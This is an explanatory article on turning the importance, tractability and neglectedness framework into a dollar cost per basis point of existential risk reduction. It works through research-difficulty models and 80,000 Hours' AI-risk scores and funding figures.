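# Using importance, tractability and neglectedness to estimate the cost of reducing existential risk

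## How three criteria become a cost per basis point

The ITN framework compares the world's problems by importance (how much good a full solution would do), tractability (how far extra effort would advance a solution) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem gets now). It comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide where their money and work will help others most. With exact definitions, multiplying the three factors gives the good that one more dollar does. If the problem is a threat to humanity's survival, the same multiplication gives the cost of making that threat slightly less likely.

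### Basis points, and what people would pay for them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other catastrophe from which civilisation would never recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the key yardstick for long-run welfare is whether an action raises or lowers this risk. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours cites his argument in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* when choosing how to measure the size of a problem. A single project can shift the probability only slightly, so a convenient unit is the basis point, one hundredth of a percentage point. Basis points measure absolute changes, so cutting a risk from 3% to 2.99% removes one basis point, while cutting it by a hundredth of its value, to 2.97%, removes three.

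A donor wants to know the marginal cost, the price of the next basis point. An average over past spending can mislead badly. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016) gives the example of mass vaccination in *Prospecting for Gold*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Oxford. Fifteen or twenty years before the talk, vaccination was probably the best buy in global health. The Gates Foundation then paid for much of it, and the best remaining option does less per dollar. The talk separates this marginal question from the absolute question of how much the world should spend on a problem in total. Climate change may warrant enormous total spending and still be a poor use of the next dollar, because it already receives so much money. Individuals and small groups need the marginal answer, though a society dividing up its whole budget often needs the absolute one.

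Published figures in dollars per basis point mix a cost with a willingness to pay. The cost is the amount of money needed to lower the probability of catastrophe by one basis point, and it depends on the problem and the projects available. Willingness to pay depends on how bad the funder thinks the catastrophe would be, how much money it has and what else that money could buy. In its global health and wellbeing portfolio, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, tried to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money between areas until the last dollar in each does the same good. A funder who applied that rule to existential risk would have a maximum price per basis point, set by the good its last dollar does elsewhere. If that maximum is $100 million and a project lowers the risk by a basis point for $15 million, the two figures are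 consistent and the project is well worth funding. Someone who mistook the maximum for an estimate of cost would think the project almost seven times as expensive as it is.

### Three criteria for choosing causes

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the framework around 2013, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *ITN framework*. He was then working for GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. The early uses were informal, and nobody multiplied the criteria together. Promising causes generally stood out on at least one criterion. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky looked for areas of American policy where a philanthropist might be useful. A follow-up, Coefficient Giving's *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, sorted the candidates by the criterion on which each stood out. Criminal justice reform appeared under tractability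 because it seemed unusually ripe for change, and labour mobility appeared among the long shots of outstanding importance.

*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) gives the funder's view that the three criteria are proxies for expected cost-effectiveness where estimating it directly is "too difficult or error-prone". Health economists can often calculate the years of healthy life that an intervention buys per dollar, and 80,000 Hours calls direct comparison sensible where such data exist and the outcomes are alike. It says these conditions usually don't hold for political advocacy, where circumstances keep shifting; original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take; and fields with no known or well-studied interventions. Direct estimates are also difficult for existential risk because nobody can count the extinctions that past spending averted.

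The names of the three criteria are imprecise, though, which can cause confusion. In his talk, Cotton-Barratt prefers "uncrowdedness" to "neglectedness" because some people call a problem neglected when they mean that it should get more resources. Coefficient Giving still defines neglectedness in roughly that way, as whether a cause "receives adequate attention and resources". Judging neglectedness by that definition already involves judging importance, since how much is adequate depends on how much the problem matters. Multiplying by importance then counts it twice.

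### The identity

Exact definitions remove that overlap. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, had already derived a similar product from a model of research problems. The 2016 talk presents it as an identity, which holds for any problem whatever:

```
dV/dW  =  dV/(dS/S)  ×  (dS/S)/(dW/W)  ×  1/W
```

V is value, W is the total work on the problem and S is progress towards a solution. A "d" marks a small change, so dV/dW on the left is the value of a little extra work, or marginal cost-effectiveness. The expression dS/S is a small gain in progress as a proportion of the progress so far, and dW/W is the equivalent proportion for work.

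The first factor on the right is importance, the value of a one per cent advance in the solution. Cotton-Barratt takes it to track roughly how important the whole problem is. The second is tractability, the percentage by which the solution advances when work grows by one per cent, which economists call an elasticity. The last is neglectedness, the proportional increase in work divided by the absolute increase, (dW/W)/dW, which simplifies to one over the amount of work already being done.

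80,000 Hours developed its own quantitative version with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, and wrote it in units instead of derivatives. Importance, or "scale", is good done per percent of the problem solved. Tractability, or "solvability", is percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources. Neglectedness is percent increase in resources per extra person or dollar. Multiplying the three terms cancels the percent solved and the percent increase in resources, leaving good done per extra person or dollar.

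Cotton-Barratt concedes that the split is "mathematically trivial", since everything cancels, and that it looks like a complication. The defence is that the parts are easier to interpret and measure than the whole, and that precise terms stop people from using the same words to mean different things. (Critics have since called the exercise circular.) For example, we can estimate a problem's neglectedness from a budget and its importance from a forecast of damage, which leaves only tractability to guess. If we instead guess directly what one more dollar achieves, we have to guess all three at once.

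Multiplying the criteria also changes which causes qualify. Under the informal criteria, a cause could get onto the list by being outstanding in one respect. In a product, one factor near zero makes the result small even if the others are high. The talk gives two examples. Spending an hour helping a single bee is easy and nobody else is doing it, but it fails on scale. Perpetual motion machines would be wonderful and almost nobody is working on them, but they fail on tractability.

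### Progress relative to what?

The elasticity version measures new progress against the progress already made, whereas 80,000 Hours measures it against the whole problem. If a problem is 10% solved and 1% more work would bring it to 10.05%, progress would grow by 0.5%, so the elasticity is 0.5. The gain is 0.05 percentage points of the whole problem, so tractability in 80,000 Hours' sense is 0.05. The importance terms differ by the same factor of ten in the other direction, so both versions give the same product. Combining the tractability from one version with the importance from the other would make the answer ten times too high or too low.

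MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, suggest using relative progress when the measure is a concrete count, such as bednets distributed, and absolute changes when it is already a percentage of the problem solved. Absolute changes usually suit existential risk, because there is no stock of past progress to count and progress is measured as a share of the whole problem. 80,000 Hours is slightly imprecise here, asking in one place what fraction "of the problem" a doubling of resources would solve and in another what fraction of the "remaining" problem. The two agree as long as importance refers to the risk that remains today.

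The same authors have a more basic reservation about dividing by the work already done. Under logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total resources brings the same progress, tractability is a constant that reflects how hard the problem is. Under linear returns, where every dollar achieves as much as the last, tractability in the formula rises in proportion to total work, even though the problem gets no easier. Neglectedness falls to compensate, so the final answer is still right, but neither factor means much by itself.

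MacAskill and colleagues therefore offer a variant that multiplies the average return by leverage, the ratio of the marginal return to the average return. The average return is all the progress there is to make divided by all the work it would take, including work nobody has done yet. If a full solution would cost $1 billion, the average million dollars solves 0.1% of the problem; if the next million would solve 0.3%, leverage is three. With linear returns, leverage stays at one however much anyone has spent. The variant is tidier in theory, but it requires the total cost of a solution, which nobody knows for most existential risks. Estimating the effect of doubling present effort, by contrast, at least concerns the near future.

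### From the identity to a price

To get dollars per basis point, replace "good done" with probability. Let r be the probability of existential catastrophe that a full solution would remove, R the dollars going to the problem, and s the share of the problem that a doubling of R would solve. Doubling costs another R dollars and removes r × s of probability. Each of those dollars therefore removes r × s / R on average. A basis point is a probability of 0.0001, so

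```
cost of one basis point  =  0.0001 × R / (r × s)
```

This expression doesn't include how bad the catastrophe would be, so two people who disagree completely about the value of future generations can agree on the cost of a basis point and differ only over what they would pay for it. The share s is an expected value. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction.

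As an invented example, suppose that supervolcanic eruptions carry a 0.4% probability of existential catastrophe (r = 0.004), that $30 million will go towards preventing one over the next decade (R = $30 million), and that doubling this sum would solve 5% of the problem (s = 0.05). The extra $30 million would then reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.004 × 0.05 = 0.0002, or two basis points, at a cost of $15 million per basis point.

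Working through the three factors takes longer but gives the same answer. Solving one per cent of the problem reduces existential risk by 0.4 basis points (importance). A one per cent increase in resources solves 0.05 per cent of the problem (tractability), and one per cent of the budget is $300,000 (neglectedness). So $300,000 buys a reduction of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 basis points, which is $15 million per basis point.

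The $15 million figure is the average cost per basis point across the doubling, and the next dollar buys slightly more risk reduction than that average implies. If returns are logarithmic, the cost per basis point starts at the average multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), or $10.4 million, and rises to $20.8 million by the time the budget reaches $60 million. A second doubling would cost $60 million for the same two basis points. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in r and s, so the simple formula is good enough for most purposes, but a donor giving $100 million would pay more per basis point than one giving $100,000.

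Larger errors come from combining inputs that differ in scope or time period. *ITN 201*, a guide to the pitfalls of such rough calculations, warns against using a broad definition of a problem to estimate its importance and a narrow one to count its spending. The same mistake can affect tractability. Suppose volcanologists with other aims will spend a further $90 million on work that happens to help. An estimator can exclude that money, as 80,000 Hours usually does with indirect effort, and ask what doubling the $30 million would achieve. Including it raises R to $120 million, but the cost per basis point stays at $15 million if doubling that larger sum would solve 20% of the problem. Combining the $30 million budget with the 20% share gives $3.75 million, a quarter of the correct figure. Time periods must also match, because 80,000 Hours counts annual spending. If $30 million were the annual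 budget, but solving 5% of the problem took ten years of doubled spending, the true cost would be $150 million per basis point.

The formula still needs an estimate of s. 80,000 Hours calls solvability typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires a forecast, while the other two can often be based on things that already exist. Any error in s changes the estimated cost by the same factor. If doubling the volcano budget would solve 0.5% of the problem instead of 5%, each basis point would cost $150 million.

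## Estimating tractability when nobody knows how hard the problem is

Nobody can observe what a doubled budget would have achieved, so the share s has to come from a model or a guess. In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) models problems so unfamiliar that we don't know even the order of magnitude of the effort they will take, such as developing an economical fusion reactor or a concrete description of human values. He calls the models "quite crude but easy to work with" and offers them as a starting point for rough estimates.

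### The box model

Each problem has a difficulty D, measured here in dollars. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the whole problem. Since we don't know D, each extra dollar buys a small chance of success. The model suits one-off problems such as research questions and perhaps political campaigns. It doesn't suit giving a laptop to every child, which is hard but has a cost we can estimate fairly well.

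Cotton-Barratt assumes that D lies between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, and that every doubling of spending within those bounds is equally likely to contain it. On a logarithmic scale the distribution is a flat box. Honest beliefs would look more like a hump, but over the central range of Cotton-Barratt's illustration the box is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two. The chance of success before spending reaches z is the fraction of the box already covered:

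```
chance of success by z  =  ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)
```

Suppose that D lies somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion. That range contains three tenfold increases, so each has a one in three chance of bringing success. If we have spent $10 million and failed, we can rule out the first third of the box, and each of the two remaining tenfold increases now has a one in two chance. In general, after spending z without success, the chance that the next dollar solves the problem is

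```
chance from the next dollar  =  1 / (z × ln(y/z))
```

In the example this is about one in 46 million. The next $1 million has about a 2% chance of success.

So far the model assumes that the problem will be solved by y. If the chance of success by then is only p, because the problem may be impossible or harder than y, the expression becomes p / (z × ln(y/z)). We can write this as k/z, where k = p/ln(y/z). Continued failure narrows the range left between z and y, which raises k, but it also makes it more likely that the problem is impossible, which lowers p and therefore k. If p starts at 50%, k slowly rises, and at most doubles between the start of the range and its end.

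The 1/z factor doesn't depend on the exact shape of the box. Someone with no idea of the scale of D could start from a power law instead. If z dollars have failed to solve the problem, the next dollar then has a chance of α/z of solving it, where α governs how often extreme difficulties occur. Cotton-Barratt prefers the box for practical use because an upper bound is easier to guess than α.

Partial knowledge of D makes tractability harder to estimate. If a solution needs some research of unknown difficulty plus $1 billion of predictable construction, the first $100 million can't solve the problem. If a slow but certain method costs $100 billion, the probability that would otherwise be spread above that figure is concentrated at it, because nobody will need to spend more.

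Another limit of the box model is that failure shows only that D exceeds z, whatever the money was spent on. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a solver who can pay to devise new approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed. The problem may be easy or hard, which determines how quickly a valid approach succeeds. A failed attempt could therefore mean a flawed approach or a hard problem. The best policy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, whereas a solver who knew the difficulty would never return to one. The box model's k is at best an average over approaches, so a particular grant could do much better or worse.

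### From a chance of success to a benefit per dollar

Most research problems get solved eventually, so an extra dollar mainly brings the solution forward. Cotton-Barratt first takes a sole funder who can spend a dollar on research today or invest it for a year and spend it then. Total research by the end of next year is the same either way (apart from the interest). Spending today adds a chance k/z of having the solution a year sooner. If that year is worth B, then

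```
benefit of spending the dollar now  =  k × B / z
```

In the formula kB/z, B is scale, 1/z is neglectedness and k is tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three criteria, and he takes the match as some evidence that they are robust. The formula also gives tractability a numerical value, which the informal version lacked. Unspent money earns interest at a rate i, so the funder should keep spending until kB/z falls to i. With 3% interest and k = 1/15, that happens when total spending to date is about twice the annual benefit of a solution.

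Most problems have other funders, whose plans an extra dollar may not change. If the solution would arrive in a year when the world spends R on the problem, an extra dollar now brings it forward by 1/R years. Suppose annual spending grows at a rate f from today's level R₀. The box model then gives a constant chance of success of about f × p / ln(y/z) each year. Later years count for less, because a dollar is a smaller part of a bigger budget. Adding up all the years multiplies the annual benefit by about 1/f, the growth rate cancels, and the result is

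```
benefit per extra dollar  =  p × B / (R₀ × ln(y/z))
```

Cotton-Barratt applies this to fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion if it succeeds, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the expected benefit is 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 per dollar spent.

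This formula divides by annual spending, while the sole funder's divides by all spending to date. If fusion budgets had grown by 5% a year, spending to date would be about $100 billion and kB/z would be only $1.09. The $1.09 is what the funder gains by spending a dollar this year instead of next. The $22 is the gain from a dollar that fusion would otherwise never have received, which could speed up a solution in any future year. Cotton-Barratt thinks most of his simplifications introduce errors of no more than a factor of two or three. The inputs are much more uncertain, and he presents the fusion result only as a reason to do a more careful calculation.

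The same k gives the share of a problem that a doubling would solve. Raising total spending from z to 2z covers ln 2 of the remaining ln(y/z), so

```
s  =  p × ln 2 / ln(y/z)
```

With the fusion inputs, s is 0.5 × 0.69 / 4.6, or about 7.5%. Other inputs give the following shares.

| Chance of success by y (p) | y = 10z | y = 100z | y = 1,000z | y = 1,000,000z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
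| 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Raising y from ten times past spending to a million times lowers s only sixfold, because s depends on y through a logarithm. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than importance and neglectedness, though it is the hardest of the three to estimate. He makes exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, where p is tiny, and for problems we know are far from a solution, such as sending people to other stars, where present spending hasn't reached the box yet.

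### Fields with many problems

A field such as medicine contains thousands of problems, so its returns needn't depend on one lucky breakthrough. Cotton-Barratt argues that the field's returns will still be roughly logarithmic, both in expectation beforehand and in the record afterwards. The argument assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more or less valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

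Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first. There are about as many problems costing $1 million to $10 million as there are costing $10 million to $100 million, and the two groups are worth about the same, but the second costs ten times as much to finish. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore brings about the same benefit as the last, and each doubling brings about the same benefit as the previous doubling. Researchers who could pick the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost would see a similar pattern, though perhaps over a different range of spending.

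The logarithmic pattern weakens if researchers know nothing about how hard each problem is and divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. Cotton-Barratt tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. The marginal return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of the return after 200, rather than the fifth that logarithmic returns would give. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of two, because researchers were running out of problems and concentrating on the few left. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He suspects this distortion is mostly an artefact, since real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

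Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites supporting data on drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and historical research progress. But diminishing returns can take other forms. The EA Forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* assumes that the cost-effectiveness of a funder's opportunities follows a power law. If the funder takes the best ones first, the marginal return is proportional to total spending raised to the power −η, where η depends on how rare the best opportunities are. Returns are logarithmic only when η is one. Open Philanthropy used 0.375 in 2021 for the charities that GiveWell recommends. With that value, each doubling of total spending achieves about 1.5 times as much as the last, so s would depend on how much people had already spent.

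In the comments, Cotton-Barratt agrees that his spreadsheet example is the special case where η is one. He still favours the log-uniform assumption for the difficulty of research breakthroughs, but suggests that a power law may suit research funding, where mediocre projects are plentiful.

### How much can tractability vary?

In a 2022 post, Thomas Kwa argues that most problems worth considering lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. If returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that even on very hard projects, such as starting a Mars colony. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such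 problems are rare. Calling one cause 100 times more tractable than another is therefore a strong claim.

The box model supports this for problems that we know we can solve. With p at 100%, a doubling would solve as little as 1% only if y were about 10³⁰ times past spending. But if p is 10%, y only has to be 1,000 times past spending. Very low tractability nearly always comes from doubt about whether a solution is possible. Kwa mostly leaves out that doubt, but does exempt problems that may be unsolvable in theory and problems that nobody has a plan to solve.

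Often a problem is solvable, but the available approach can solve only part of it. *ITN 201* gives the example of technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Its author doubts that any amount of this research could reduce the risk from rogue AI agents to about zero. If an approach could remove at most 2% of a risk, however many times its resources were doubled, the first doubling would probably remove much less than 2%.

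The guide also describes how the hundredfold range can make a vaguely defined cause look better than it is. Suppose we widen a cause to include neglected problems that are 1,000 times as important as the original but that nobody can do anything about. Importance rises a thousandfold, but someone relying on Kwa's rule would reduce tractability by at most a hundredfold. The cause would then look at least ten times better, even though the next dollar would pay for the same work.

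Kwa's range also depends on logarithmic returns. Under linear returns, tractability depends on past spending. If we have paid to haul away one truckload of rubbish out of 1,000, doubling our spending removes only another 0.1% of the pile. It then makes more sense to estimate directly what share of the pile a dollar removes. Returns can also increase at first. Cotton-Barratt, replying to Kwa, pointed out that going from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of developing a COVID vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have.

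A single best guess of difficulty can mislead even where the box model is reasonable. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) warns that people who think a problem is just out of reach may conclude that their own effort will be enough to solve it. Suppose others will spend $100 million, we can add $20 million, and our best guess is that the problem takes $110 million. Taken literally, that guess means our $20 million is certain to make the difference. If we instead spread our uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 billion, our chance of making the difference is ln(1.2)/ln(1,000), or 2.6%. A best guess of $200 million would err in the other direction, making the same contribution look worthless.

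Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) develops a related idea from a note by Cotton-Barratt. It assumes that a unit of effort shifts the odds of a good outcome by a fixed proportion. The gain in probability is then proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the true chance of a good outcome without our help. The gain is largest when q is 50% and close to zero when q is near 0% or 100%. If we know that q is 50%, q(1 − q) is 0.25. If q is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, our overall estimate is still 50%, but q(1 − q) is 0.0099 either way, about 25 times smaller.

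Forethought uses the model to estimate how much people can do to make the future go very well if humanity survives. Allowing for uncertainty about q reduces the estimated effect of effort by about 60%. The reduction is smaller for efforts to ensure survival itself, partly because events such as nuclear near misses give us some evidence about the odds. Both reductions are modest compared with the range in the table above, but in the model the effect of effort can be arbitrarily small if we are nearly certain that the outcome is settled one way or the other.

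### Problems with a deadline

The 2014 model defines B as the value of getting a solution one year sooner, because a solution such as a fusion reactor is still worth having if it arrives ten years late. But a safety measure is worth nothing if it arrives after an existential catastrophe, so we need total spending to reach D before some deadline, such as the arrival of the technology that creates the danger.

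Let T be all the money that people will have spent on the problem by the deadline, including the z already spent. If T falls within the box, the chance of a solution in time is p × ln(T/z) / ln(y/z). An extra dollar today raises T by a dollar and therefore raises this chance by

```
p / (T × ln(y/z))  =  k / T
```

The divisor is now total spending by the deadline. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses the same rule to compare work on different risks, with the marginal chance of success inversely proportional to the resources a problem will receive before we need the solution.

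Suppose people have spent $100 million on a risk and will have spent T = $1 billion by the deadline, with p = 0.5 and y = $10 billion. Then k is about 0.11, and others have a 25% chance of solving the problem without us. If leaving the problem unsolved would bring a 4% chance of existential catastrophe, an extra dollar lowers the risk by 0.04 × k/T, so reducing the risk by one basis point costs $23 million. Dividing by past spending instead of T would give $2.3 million, which underestimates the cost by a factor of ten.

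The example also shows which probability belongs in the cost formula. The remaining risk, r, is 3%, because others may solve the problem first. Another $1 billion would raise the chance of a solution by 7.5 percentage points, which removes 0.3 percentage points of risk, or 10% of r. So if r already allows for other people's future work, as a forecast of catastrophe normally does, s should be 10% instead of 7.5%. The average cost across the doubling is then about $33 million per basis point, the same as dividing $1 billion by the 0.3-point reduction directly.

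Growth in funding cancelled out of the fusion formula, but it matters a great deal here. If annual spending has long grown by 20% a year and keeps doing so for another ten years, T will be about six times spending to date and 37 times this year's budget. Setting B in the fusion formula to the full value of averting a catastrophe, while still dividing by this year's budget, would overstate the value of an extra dollar by a factor of 37.

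When the deadline is uncertain, the early possibilities count for more, because a dollar does more if the deadline comes early. Suppose T is equally likely to be $200 million or $1.8 billion. Its average is $1 billion, but the average of 1/T is 2.8 times as large as 1/($1 billion). In 2015, Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI safety, comparing work for a world where human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work for one where it arrived 20 to 70 years later. Based on the median answers from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the early scenario was about a fifth as likely as the later one, but the later problem would receive ten times the resources. After adjusting for how well present work could be aimed at each scenario, Cotton-Barratt estimated that extra work on the early one was about three times as valuable. Each question received only five to eight answers, and those for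 the ratio of resources ranged from 1.4 to 30.

These results assume that our spending doesn't affect other people's. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that work today attracts more work later, so that a 1% increase in the total to date becomes a 1% increase in the total at the deadline. An extra dollar now then adds T/z dollars by the deadline. Multiplying that by k/T gives k/z, so past spending is the divisor again. With the researchers' median answers, this model makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. He expects the truth to lie between the two models. In the invented example, that would put the cost between $2.3 million and $23 million per basis point, although it could exceed $23 million if other funders cut their spending in response to ours.

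## What 80,000 Hours' scores imply for AI risk

In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated s for AI risk as one of three scores that readers could add together. The scores convert back into r, R and s in the cost formula, which give a cost per basis point.

### The scoring rubric

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much and one extra point means about 3.2 times as much (the square root of ten). Users add the three scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the underlying numbers. The scale keeps scores readable when problems differ greatly. For example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming, a gap of about seven points.

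| Score | Scale: extinction risk removed by a full solution | Neglectedness: annual spending, or full-time staff | Solvability: share solved by a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less, 1 person | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million, 10 people | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million, 100 people | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million, 1,000 people | 10% |
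| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion, 10,000 people | 1% |

Solvability used to be a qualitative score. In 2017, 80,000 Hours redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve, so that the three factors would multiply cleanly. It suggested doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, and 1% where progress is slow.

80,000 Hours' 2016 scores already made AI risk over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts, an online guide to the movement's ideas. Such a comparison requires weighing different kinds of benefit against each other. In the current rubric, reducing extinction risk by one basis point counts as much as saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain, but they don't affect the cost of reducing extinction risk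 by a basis point.

### A price from the 2017 scores

In 80,000 Hours' 2017 profile of AI risk, Robert Wiblin gave the problem 15 points for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. He based the scores on a 1% to 10% chance that machine intelligence would cause a serious catastrophe within 100 years, annual funding of $10 million, and a guess that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by about 1%.

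A scale score of 15 is halfway between 1% and 10% on the logarithmic scale, so r is about 3.2%. Doubling the budget costs $10 million and removes a hundredth of that risk, or 3.2 basis points. Each basis point therefore costs about $3.2 million.

The total score of 27 gives the same cost. 80,000 Hours has a table that converts total scores into the effect of one extra person. At 28 points, one person reduces existential risk by 0.001%, or a tenth of a basis point. At 27, the effect is 3.2 times smaller, about 0.03 basis points. The rubric gives one full-time worker the same neglectedness score as $100,000 a year, so the cost is $3.2 million per basis point. Both methods use the same definitions, so their agreement only confirms the arithmetic.

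This price is calculated from 80,000 Hours' scores, but the organisation has not put it forward itself. It calls its conversions from scores to impact "extremely approximate" and prefers to use the scores for comparing problems. Even then, it is reasonably confident in ranking two problems only when their scores differ by at least four points, a factor of 100.

Two of the inputs also fit the formula loosely. A "serious catastrophe" might not be existential, and if only half of such catastrophes would be, each basis point of existential risk reduction costs twice as much. Wiblin reported a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, so an extra $100,000 might not have bought an extra year of research.

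### How the price changes with its inputs

The cost per basis point is inversely proportional to the risk. Removing a basis point costs $1 million at the top of Wiblin's range, 10%, and $10 million at the bottom. The cost also depends on how long spending must stay doubled, which the scores don't specify. If removing 1% of the risk took ten years of doubled spending, a basis point would cost $32 million. Wiblin's risk estimate covers a century, and doubling the budget for the whole century would cost about $320 million per basis point.

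Solvability has the least support of the three scores. Wiblin argued that rapid early progress was likely because the easiest discoveries had not yet been made, but 80,000 Hours uses a doubling that solves 1% of a problem as an example of slow progress. In Cotton-Barratt's box model, 1% per doubling corresponds to a 10% chance of solving the problem by the time spending reaches 1,000 times its past total. The more optimistic inputs from the fusion example give 7.5% per doubling, which would lower the price to about $420,000.

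In a new profile for 80,000 Hours in 2022, Benjamin Hilton put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at about 10%, and spending in 2020 at around $50 million. He called the problem "moderately tractable" without giving a percentage. If s stays at 1%, the price is $5 million, which is higher than Wiblin's because the budget is five times as large but the risk is only about three times as high. Hilton thought the risk could be as low as 0.5% or well above 50%, which would make the price $100 million or less than $1 million.

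80,000 Hours has since replaced that profile too. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, introduced the current one, which focuses on AI systems that might seek power and disempower humanity. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes the work as tractable but gives no scores and no figure for what a doubling would achieve. Arden Koehler, the organisation's website director, has said it stopped using numerical scores because the calculations weren't driving its views and the results seemed more precise than they were.

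The three factors still influence 80,000 Hours' ranking, but it now presents them in words or rough ratios. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, co-founder Benjamin Todd points out that AI risks receive less than 1% of the investment that global health does. Because the stakes are also existential, he thinks work on AI risks is plausibly 100 times as effective as work on global health.

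Meanwhile, the budget has grown much larger. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists grants totaling roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff expect to move about $1 billion in AI grants from their main funding partner that year. These totals leave out safety work funded directly by AI companies and governments, but they also count some money twice and include grants for other purposes, such as the welfare of AI systems.

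| Inputs | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| 2017 scores: 3.2% risk, $10 million a year, 1% solved by a doubling | $3.2 million |
| Same, with a risk of 10% | $1 million |
| Same, with a risk of 1% | $10 million |
| Same, with 7.5% solved by a doubling | $420,000 |
| Same, with the doubling sustained for ten years | $32 million |
| 2022 profile: 10% risk, $50 million | $5 million |
| 10% risk, 2025 giving of $0.55 billion | $55 million |
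| 10% risk, 2026 giving of $1.8 billion | $180 million |

The last three rows use the 2017 solvability estimate of 1%, because 80,000 Hours has not published a newer one. For the price to have stayed at $3.2 million, doubling the 2026 budget would have to solve 57% of the problem. Solvability may well have changed since 2017, but it is unclear in which direction. Researchers can now experiment on capable AI systems and have many more concrete proposals to test. But 80,000 Hours also expects powerful systems sooner than it used to, which leaves less time for research to produce results.

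The growth in funding also suggests that the original price was too low. Because the problem has a deadline, R should be total spending by that date, unless early money attracts the later money. In 2025 alone, donors gave about 55 times the $10 million in Wiblin's profile. If we had used the 2025 total as R in 2017 and kept s at 1%, the price would have been about $175 million.

### Errors and averages

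Suppose that each of the three factors could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and that the errors are independent. The price is then uncertain by a factor of about 54, rather than 1,000, because all three errors are unlikely to be at their worst in the same direction at once. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so three errors of one factor of ten each combine to √3, or about 1.73, factors of ten. The 2017 price would lie between $59,000 and $170 million.

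The forecaster NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, is less concerned about wide inputs because multiplying many wide distributions often produces a narrower one. If the factors are independent, the product is narrower than the 1,000-fold range from multiplying the extremes, but still wider than any single factor.

Assuming a tenfold error in R is probably too pessimistic, though even basic counts can be uncertain. Hilton's 90% interval for the number of people working on AI risk in 2022 ran from 100 to 1,500. Errors in r and s may also partly cancel. For example, someone who thinks it is nearly impossible to make advanced AI safe will probably choose a high r and a low s.

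Averaging an uncertain price can introduce a further error. Suppose a project is equally likely to cost $1 million or $100 million per basis point. The average of the two prices is $50.5 million per basis point. But a donor who gives $100 million will get either 100 basis points or one, an average of 50.5, or about $2 million per basis point. A donor with a fixed budget who wants to reduce the risk as much as possible should use the second calculation. Similarly, if the two ends of Wiblin's range of 1% to 10% are equally likely, the expected risk is 5.5% and the price falls from $3.2 million to $1.8 million.

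When the distributions are wide, the mean cost per basis point of risk reduction can be far higher than the cost implied by the mean risk reduction per dollar. In NunoSempere's model of technical AI safety research, the mean cost is about $94 billion per basis point, because the research achieves almost nothing in some simulations. The mean risk reduction per dollar implies a cost of about $7 million per basis point, and the median cost is $27 million.

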